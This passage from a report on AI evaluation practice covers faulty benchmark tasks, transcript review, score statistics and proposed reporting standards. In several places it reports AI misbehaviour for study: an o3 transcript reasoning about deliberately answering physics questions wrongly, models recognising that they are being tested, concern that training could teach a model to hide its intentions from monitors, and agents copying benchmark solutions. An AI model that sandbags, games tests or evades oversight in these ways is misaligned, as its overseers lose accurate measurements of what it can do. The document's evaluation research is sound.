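A model can also fail a task because the task is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved these 138 tasks in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not requested.

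OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve those, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the gap between that score and 100% might therefore have come from the benchmark rather than the models.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, probably because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks, and its reasoning on one included details from the software's release notes that weren't in the task. OpenAI found signs of such exposure in every frontier model it tested, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

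In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers identified weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions, as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Frontier models had reached a score of 80.3%, which means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound even on the lower count of broken ones. So at least 56 of those passes, and probably more, were on broken tasks.

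*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

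Zhu, Jin and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch faults like these. It asks whether a model can solve each task if and only if it has the ability under test, and whether the grader accepts an answer if and only if the model has completed the task. These are some of its more specific requirements:

| Part of the test | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Tools | Stated versions, reliable access and a halt to the test if an outside service fails |
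| Environment | A clean start for each task, no access to the answers and a setup that doesn't change after release |
| Tasks | Verified answers, ideally a program that can solve each task automatically, and a check of surprising results |
| Grader | Acceptance of equivalent answers, protection against guessing, and tests that cover unusual cases |
| AI judge | Evidence that its scores are accurate, consistent and in agreement with people's |
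| Report | Known flaws and their effect on scores, statistical uncertainty and baselines for comparison |

The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench and SWE-bench. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The team also used CVE-Bench as a case study, and fixing its faults removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

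τ-bench Airline shows that one benchmark can be wrong in both directions. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, because those tasks ask for something the policy forbids and the correct outcome is no change. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks that could make a correct agent fail. They measured the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five of five attempts, a stricter standard than pass@5. Without the faulty tasks, the average across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

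Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults in tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the average score. The models might not have solved 40% of a repaired benchmark, because the corrected tasks could still have been harder than the rest. Evaluators who find broken tasks should publish the score with and without them, and explain how they decided which tasks to check.

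### What to report about transcript review

People found many of these faults only by reading the transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) matches this method to items on the checklist. Transcripts can show whether the tools stayed available, whether an agent found the answers, and whether it tried to pass by listing every possibility. They are less useful for faults that leave no trace in the agent's behaviour.

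Long tests produce too much text for people to read in full. In one case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and tool faults. Newer software such as *Transect* (2026) summarises long transcripts and links to the original passages so that readers can check the summary.

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of transcripts before building an automated scanner, then testing the scanner against people's judgements. In their Cybench example, a search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals. They replaced it with a language model, which agreed almost perfectly with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. Refusals are fairly easy to define, so a scanner for subtle cheating may be much less accurate.

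When cheating is rare, even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. People therefore need to check the flagged transcripts to remove false alarms, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the scanner missed.

The choice of scanner also has important consequences for the findings, as *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found when it tried three language models as the scanner to check whether models' answers match their reasoning. So a statement that "we reviewed the transcripts and found no cheating" has limited value by itself. The report should name the scanning model and publish its instructions, the number of transcripts it covered, its error rates and what the evaluators did with flagged attempts.

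If evaluators can publish transcripts, even for a sample of tasks, others can look for problems the evaluators missed. After users discovered that agents could find solutions in SWE-bench's project histories, they went back through the published transcripts to assess the effect on the leaderboard.

### Signs that a model recognised the test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use or deliberately perform worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would count against it.

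Dubois and colleagues provide a scanner that searches transcripts for a model's remarks about tests, scenarios or the purpose of an evaluation. It classifies each transcript as showing awareness of being tested, not showing it, or unclear, and records whether the signs appear only in the model's private reasoning. A report should give the number of transcripts of each kind and quote the details that made the model suspicious, since evaluators can often fix them. For example, error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, had revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

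The report could also compare scores from runs with and without such remarks, although a difference wouldn't prove that recognizing the test changed the scores. A model may write more on hard tasks and so have more chances to mention a test. A better check is to remove the details that suggest a test and run the same tasks again.

If the scanner finds no remarks about being tested, that is weak evidence that the model took the test for real use. The model might recognise a test without writing this down, or write it in reasoning that the evaluators can't see. The scanner may also miss a remark. Dubois and colleagues list how best to detect such awareness as an open question in the field.

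Training can also remove a model's remarks about the test environment. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the test environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, since that model could have learned to evade detection.

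Evaluators should state whether they could read the model's full reasoning and whether the developer's training discouraged the model from mentioning tests. An outside evaluator may have to rely on the developer's word about the training.

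## When is a difference between two reported scores real?

Two scores can differ by chance even if the evaluators used identical configurations. A confidence interval shows roughly how large a gap chance could produce, but an ordinary interval leaves out the effects of the scaffold, the budget and the environment.

### Tasks, runs and configurations

A score depends partly on which tasks the evaluators happened to choose. A model that solves 60% of one set of 50 hacking tasks might solve 50% or 70% of another set that is just as good.

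Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same configuration differed by up to 6 points between runs. In two attempts at one task, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens, after which it wrote "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

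Results still varied in both attempts, even though both used a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. This setting also lowered one model's average score from 31% to 20%, so evaluators who use it only to reduce noise may measure a weaker configuration.

A model's score can vary much more between configurations than between runs. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one of the team's scaffolds and 34.9% in the other, with standard deviations between runs of only 1.1 and 1.5 points. More runs in the second scaffold would have made that average more precise but would not have revealed the gap. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, in a passage quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

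### A worked example with 50 tasks

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from its true value by chance. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks with one attempt each, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks (60%) with scaffold X and 34 (68%) with scaffold Y. The standard errors are 6.9 and 6.6 points. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the 8-point gap would be √(6.9² + 6.6²), or about 9.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for Y's advantage would then be 8 ± 19 points, or −11 to +27 points.

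But both scaffolds attempted the same tasks, so the results can be paired:

| | Solved with Y | Failed with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with X | 28 | 2 |
| Failed with X | 6 | 14 |

Switching to Y gained 6 tasks and lost 2. With *g* tasks gained and *l* lost, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √([*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]).

This gives a standard error of 5.6 points and a margin of about 11, so the interval runs from −3 to +19. Neither calculation shows a real difference, but they don't show that the scaffolds are equally good either, since a 15-point advantage for Y is still plausible.

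Pairing helps because a hard task tends to lower both scores. With separate sets of tasks, Y might have done better only because its tasks were easier. With the same tasks, that possibility disappears. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this through the correlation *r* between the two sets of task results:

SE² = SE(X)² + SE(Y)² − 2*r* × SE(X) × SE(Y).

In the example, *r* is about 0.67. Miller calls the gain in precision "free", because it requires no extra attempts.

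Pairing requires task-level results. The totals of 30 and 34 would be the same if Y had gained 4 tasks and lost none, or gained 20 and lost 16, but the margin of error would be about 8 points in the first case and 24 in the second. Task-level results can also show that a lead depends on very few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task.

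### When the usual margin is too narrow

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, an approximation that works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The intervals did worse on smaller benchmarks, and those for paired comparisons had the same problem.

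The 50-task example shows how this can mislead. If Y gains 4 tasks and loses none, the paired formula gives a margin of 7.6 points, so the 8-point gap looks real. But if the scaffolds were equally good, each of those four tasks would be as likely to favour X as Y, and all four would favour the same scaffold one time in eight, which is not rare. With one attempt per task, a four-task gap cannot give stronger evidence than this, however many tasks the benchmark has.

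When a model solves no tasks, which is common in tests for dangerous capabilities, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. For a model that fails all 20 tasks in a test, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 16%. For paired comparisons on small benchmarks, they recommend Bayesian methods and provide the code.

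Related tasks also make the usual margin too narrow. For example, ten tasks on the same test server provide less evidence than ten tasks on different servers, because one mistake about how the server works may make a model fail all ten. A clustered standard error accounts for this correlation within each group of tasks. Miller found that the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

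Such errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Comparing many models also produces more false alarms. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still find 0.75 differences on average. With 20 equally good models, there are 190 pairs and the average rises to 9.5. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and could support claims about which model was better only after pairing the results and correcting for the number of comparisons.

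### More tasks or more attempts

Evaluators can reduce chance variation by adding tasks or by repeating the ones they have. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*,

where *B* is the variance in the model's success rate between tasks and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeating tasks reduces only the part that comes from *W*, while adding tasks reduces both parts.

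If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. With 200 attempts, an evaluator would get a standard error of 3.5 percentage points from 200 tasks with one attempt each, and 5.4 from 40 tasks with five attempts each. Using more tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average, but many evaluators don't have more tasks because good agentic ones are expensive to build.

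Detecting a small difference between two models' scores takes many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, an evaluator would need 727 questions, assuming no variation between attempts and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. Most agentic benchmarks contain far fewer. Miller gives 969 for the same calculation because of an arithmetic slip in the variance of the difference, which should be 1/12 rather than 1/9.

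Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, an evaluator would need to run each agent about 9 times on all of SWE-bench Verified to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 times for a 1-point difference. These runs would show which agent does better on those 500 tasks, but not which would do better on 500 new ones.

### These tasks or tasks like them

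*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The two estimates are usually similar, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

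Evaluators often report one score without stating whether it estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. For example, one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 31.4% on 500 tasks. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, but the standard deviation between runs was only 1.0 point.

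Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that Starace used in his GAIA scaffold study. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the probability *p* of a correct answer follows from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1, and an 88% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of −1. The regression estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, so it can also estimate how a model would do on new questions of the same kind.

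The team applied this method to 22 models on three sets of questions: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's own summary, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models.

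The method also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table questions, their success varied more from question to question but less between attempts at the same question. Extra questions would therefore probably improve the precision of the table score more than that of the fallacy score, while extra attempts would help the fallacy score more.

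The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The regression offers some ways to check those assumptions, but a benchmark of 40 agentic tasks provides much less data for this than a large set of questions. Generalized accuracy also covers only tasks like those in the benchmark, and attacks on real networks may not resemble them.

### What an average hides about reliability

An agent that scores 60% might always solve the same 60% of tasks, or it might solve every task 60% of the time. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

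An overall score can stay stable across repeated runs even when results on individual test points change. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of how to evaluate coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability, based on practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

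| Aspect | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up after tool faults, changes in data formats and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines the two |
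| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

One measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1. An agent that solves each task in 60% of runs scores 0.04 over very many runs, but about 0.23 on average over five. Scores are therefore comparable only if the number of runs is the same. They also depend partly on accuracy, since an agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81.

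The team tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, and they broke fewer rules.

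These findings come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other scaffolds could produce different results. The team also set the temperature to zero where it could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers argue that evaluators should have to run each task several times, and that reports should include the variation between runs for each task. NIST's draft had treated the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That seems right for estimating an average, because the money can be better spent on new tasks than on repeat runs. But evaluators can't measure how consistent an agent is if they run each task only once, however many tasks they include.

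Consistency matters less in tests for dangerous capabilities if an attacker can try again. Regulators therefore need the results of every run to calculate both pass@k and the share of tasks that the model solves every time.

### What a second party needs to recompute a comparison

The most useful disclosure is a file with one row per attempt, giving the task, the configuration and the outcome. Evaluators who keep their tasks secret can still publish this file with a code in place of each task's name. Two organisations can pair their results only if they use the same codes and the same task versions.

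| Disclosure | What it lets a second party do |
|---|---|
| The outcome of every attempt, by task | Pair the results and separate variation between runs from variation between tasks |
| Groups of related tasks | Calculate clustered standard errors |
| Excluded attempts, and how refusals, faults and cheating counted | Check whether these choices produced the gap |
| Whether the score describes these tasks or a wider class, and the formula for the interval | Reproduce the interval and judge whether it fits the claim |
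| Every model and configuration that the evaluators compared | Correct for the number of comparisons |
| The full configuration behind each score | Judge whether the gap could come from something other than the model |

If evaluators can't release outcomes for each task, they can publish the four counts from the paired table. In the 50-task example, the counts 28, 2, 6 and 14 are enough to recalculate the 11-point margin. For tests with several attempts per task, they can publish the standard error of each average score and the correlation between the two sets of task averages. A reader with only the two totals can't pair the results and would have to use the 19-point margin.

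## What do the proposed reporting standards require?

Several groups have proposed voluntary standards for reporting AI evaluations. The most detailed is STREAM, which was written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report can meet STREAM's minimum requirements without giving a token limit. Other proposals also leave out conditions that matter in agentic tests.

### How STREAM works

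*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for the evaluations in a model report. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include staff from METR, SecureBio and the AI policy group GovAI. They revised the standard in response to comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing it in August 2025.

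| Group | Criteria | What the report must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat behind the test, which scores would cause concern, and an example task with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the tasks, where the answer key came from, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards and the methods used to bring out the capability |
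| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty and the results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people do on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusions, what would overturn them, forecasts for future models, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. Six of the nine criteria on construction and grading apply only if people or AI models grade the answers, and the baseline criteria depend on whether the report compares the model with people. If a program grades a cyber test and the report includes a human baseline, 20 of the 28 criteria apply.

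A report earns 0.5 points on each criterion for meeting a minimum requirement, 1 point for meeting a stricter one and 0 otherwise. Five people scored two recent model reports with a near-final version of the standard to check whether graders would agree. The team then clarified the wording.

For full credit on one STREAM criterion, a report must give the score ranges that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and state whether the evaluators chose those ranges before the test. For example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because novices score 60% and the test is probably much easier than the real work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the evaluators would need to run more tests.

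A report must also explain any changes to a test that someone else designed. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of the ProtocolQA benchmark into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well be an improvement, but readers who don't know about it might compare o3's score with results from the original version.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test well. It also counts only what appears in the report. If the human baseline is in the paper that introduced the benchmark, the developer has to repeat it in the report. This is a little more work for the developer, but readers don't have to look for the information elsewhere.

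The standard covers benchmarks, but not uplift studies or attempts by experts to misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues call it version 1, expect to revise it, and think extending it to cyber evaluations would be relatively straightforward. That seems right for most criteria, but agentic tests would need more detailed configuration criteria.

### What STREAM requires about the configuration

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
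|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had full or reduced safeguards | An estimate of how the tested versions differ in capability from the released one, if the evaluators didn't test that one |
| Safeguards | Which were active in each evaluation, and whether the evaluators tried to bypass them | How much effort they put into bypassing them, or why they didn't try, and how far refusals affected the results |
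| Elicitation | A list of methods, including prompting, sampling and any fine-tuning | A detailed description, including how the evaluators designed the prompts, the limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |
| Scaffold | Whether the evaluators used one and, for agentic tests, what it was or how they developed it | A detailed description |
| Tools | Whether the model had any and, for agentic tests, a general description | A detailed description |
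| Environment | For agentic tests, a general description | A detailed description |

The requirements on model version and safeguards are fairly demanding. In STREAM's example of a good answer, specialists spent 240 hours over six weeks developing ways around the safeguards, which lets a reader judge how closely the test matches what a determined attacker might do. STREAM recommends testing models both with and without safeguards, partly because safeguards can hide a capability. A model can also score lower without safeguards, as an OpenAI model did on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

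The rules on the rest of the configuration are looser. Elicitation, scaffold, tools and environment all fall under a single criterion, so a report can lose at most one point for omitting conditions that can change an agentic score by tens of percentage points. The token limit is required only for full credit, as is the number of runs, which falls under a separate criterion on uncertainty. A report on the cyber test with 20 applicable criteria could omit both and still earn 19 points. A regulator who uses STREAM should look at the grade for each criterion as well as the total.

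Evaluators can meet the minimum requirement for an open-source scaffold just by naming it. This saves work, but it fits poorly with the rule that information outside the report doesn't count, and the name alone doesn't identify the version.

STREAM also requires evaluators to report how the score changes under other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that they did not test this. For full credit, they must give the figures or explain why they ran no such tests. The example in the standard shows why this is useful, but also how it can go wrong:

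| Scaffold | Resource limit | How the score combines attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Average of 5 runs | 47.3% |
| Enhanced | Standard | Average of 5 runs | 52.6% |
| Enhanced | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% |

The first two rows differ only in the scaffold, so its effect is about 5 points. The second and third rows differ in both the resource limit and the way of combining attempts, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point increase comes from each. A fourth row with extended resources and the average of 5 runs would separate the two effects. It might not need new tests if the evaluators kept the results of each run.

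### NIST's draft guidance

NIST wrote its guidance mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations, whereas STREAM is for people who write or check model reports. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft groups its voluntary practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

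Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, explains that evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also state whether the benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy for it. A set of hacking puzzles, for example, directly measures skill at such puzzles but is a proxy for the ability to break into a company's network.

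The second stage includes designing the test protocol, which covers everything from the choice of tasks to the grading. Princeton University's researchers list four principles that NIST discusses for this:

| Principle | What it means for a cyber test |
|---|---|
| Comparability | The results support comparisons between models or over time |
| External validity | The conditions resemble those a real attacker would face |
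| Cost control | The test has enough tasks and attempts for a useful estimate, at an affordable price |
| Performance optimisation | The evaluators adjust prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities (NIST's term for elicitation) |

Evaluators can't always satisfy all four principles. For example, allowing a single attempt per task keeps costs down but is unrealistic if an attacker could try fifty times. Evaluators therefore need to explain in their report which principle they prioritized and why. The Princeton researchers want NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle.

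NIST intends the draft to cover AI agents as well as language models. According to the Princeton researchers, it emphasises documenting the test protocol's settings. For an agent, these should include the scaffold and the token budget. Smith also notes that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access particularly important. But NIST regards automated benchmarks as best suited to tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. An attack on a live network with active defenders is not stable over time, so the draft is a less reliable guide to evaluations that involve such attacks.

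In the third stage, evaluators quantify the uncertainty in their results and share details and data. The draft suggests they consider publishing results for each task as well as the totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for evaluating an agent's safety. When they reviewed transcripts of customer service agents, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

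NIST also advises evaluators to make qualified claims, meaning claims that don't go beyond what they tested. For example, an evaluator could report that a model solved 22% of a set of hacking tasks with a certain scaffold, in one attempt and with 2 million tokens. Claiming that the model "cannot carry out serious cyberattacks" would go far beyond this evidence, because a different scaffold or a larger token budget might change the result.

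The Princeton researchers also propose that evaluators shouldn't present a single run as proof that a model is reliable. They should state whether a person will check the model's work, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. These qualifications are especially important for readers without technical training. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge nontechnical readers.

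NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The International Network's July 2026 guidance still links to the January draft. That same month, NIST published draft templates for public documentation of AI systems and invited comments until mid-September. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft of AI 200-2, which describes an evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon. Evaluators who want to follow NIST's advice therefore have several documents to consult, some of which may still change.

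### What the International Network leaves to others

The International Network limited its guidance to existing tests with automated grading. The guidance doesn't cover agentic tests, uplift studies, tests of safeguards, evaluations of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results.

For advice on scaffolds, agent reliability and the isolated environments in which agents work, the network refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol, the reliability measures by Rabanser and colleagues, and the benchmark checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues. An evaluator who follows all four still has to decide what to report and in what form.

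The network's advice on record keeping is useful for any kind of test. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's decisions, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final. An auditor could then see how many development runs came before the published score and whether the evaluators chose the best of several "final" runs.

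These are instructions to record information, not necessarily to publish it. An evaluator could follow them and still publish only a percentage, leaving readers of the public report without the information that an auditor could get from the logs.

### Writing the plan before the test

Even a complete report may not show whether the evaluators chose the conditions after seeing the results. A developer might run one attempt per task, find the score disappointing and then report the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts. If a low score would let it release the model with fewer safeguards, it might instead run five attempts per task and then report only the single-attempt score.

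*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a pre-registration protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and register a written project plan before they collect any data. They can revise the plan later, but must document the changes and give their reasons. The team includes two members of the European Commission's AI Office and demonstrates the protocol on six cases.

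Carro and colleagues base the idea partly on medicine, where researchers in most jurisdictions must register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance and have regulators approve them. They argue that a form completed only after the test can make questionable practices look respectable. This objection also applies to STREAM, although its criteria include whether the evaluators set their score ranges before the test and whether they pre-registered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong.

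Elicitation is harder to plan than a clinical trial because evaluators find out what works by trying it. They can't register the final prompt before they begin, but they can register the tasks for the final score, the token limit, the number of attempts, the rule for counting cheating and the conditions for ending elicitation. Publishing the plan could reveal sensitive details about dangerous capabilities, so evaluators may need to deposit it with a trusted third party and publish it later or in part.

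### A one-page summary of results

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's evaluations. It is separate from Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name. The team reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and grouped the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. The card lists the languages and types of input and output that the evaluators tested. For each benchmark, it gives the score, the metric and the prompting method.

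The card makes missing information easy to spot. The example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, lists 11 capability results but gives no metric for six of them and includes no safety results. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for challenging a claim, name the team that will respond and publish deadlines for its decisions. This would help an outside evaluator who can't reproduce a score.

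But the card's format works much better for lists of questions than for agentic tests. It has columns for different kinds of prompts but none for the scaffold, the tools or the token budget. Developers could put these in the footnotes, though two developers might then include different details, which a standard format is supposed to prevent.

### Which standard covers which disclosure

The table leaves out PREP-Eval, which is mainly about planning and documenting an evaluation rather than what its final report must contain.

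| Disclosure | STREAM | NIST draft | International Network | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Minimum | General advice to share details | Record it | One card per model |
| Scaffold | Minimum, but a name is enough if it is open source | General advice to document settings | Left to other guidance | No field |
| Tools | General description as a minimum | Internet access is a key choice | Left to other guidance | No field |
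| Budget | Full credit only | General advice to document settings and control costs | Reasoning effort, but no token limit | No field |
| Attempts | Number of runs for full credit only | A setting of the protocol | Document the number and how the score combines them | Only if the metric shows it |
| Environment | General description as a minimum | Internet access is a key choice | Mostly left to other guidance | No field |
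| Safeguards | Minimum | General advice to share details | Document whether they are on, and why | Safety results, but not which safeguards were on |
| Uncertainty | Minimum | Standard errors or confidence intervals | Standard errors or intervals | No field |
| Transcripts | One example task and answer | Release is an emerging practice | Keep full logs | No field |

For agentic tests, the most serious gap is in reporting the budget. A report can earn partial credit under STREAM without stating the budget, and EvalCards does not include it. Neither standard requires a curve of the score against the token budget.

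STREAM's minimum also requires little detail about the test environment. A report could meet it by stating that the model worked "in an isolated network of virtual machines". That description omits whether the network had defenders, how much memory the machines had and how the evaluators checked that the model couldn't get out.

The standards also don't adequately cover attempts that aren't clearly successes or failures. STREAM requires agentic evaluations to explain what counts as success and, where relevant, how refusals affected the results. The network tells evaluators to look for cheating and to document problems. Neither explicitly requires evaluators to report scores under different rules for counting cheating, although METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on which rule it used.

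Finally, readers need per-task results to make a paired comparison between two configurations. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing them, but STREAM and EvalCards don't require it. A version of STREAM for cyber evaluations could close most of these gaps by splitting the elicitation criterion into separate criteria for the scaffold, the budget and the environment, and by adding the token limit and number of attempts to the minimum requirements.

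Even with these changes, perfect grades would not make two results comparable. STREAM's criteria apply to each report separately, so two evaluators could describe completely different configurations and both get perfect grades. Good disclosure lets readers see that the configurations differ and what would have to change for them to match.

### A worked disclosure record

In an invented example, a developer and a government institute test the same model on the same 50 cyber tasks. The developer reports a score of 40% and the institute reports 22%.

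| Field | Developer's test | Institute's test | Does it block the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release version | Release version | No |
| Safeguards | Off | Off | No |
| Tasks | 50 tasks, version 1.2 | The same | No |
| Scaffold | Developer's own, version 3.4 | Common scaffold, version 1.0 | Yes |
| Tools | Command line and Python | The same | No |
| Token limit per attempt, including input | 10 million | 2 million | Yes |
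| Attempts per task | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| What counts as solving a task | Success in at least one attempt | Success in the only attempt | Yes |
| Environment | Simulated network, no internet, no defenders | The same | No |
| How cheating counts | As failure | Not stated | Yes, until the institute explains |
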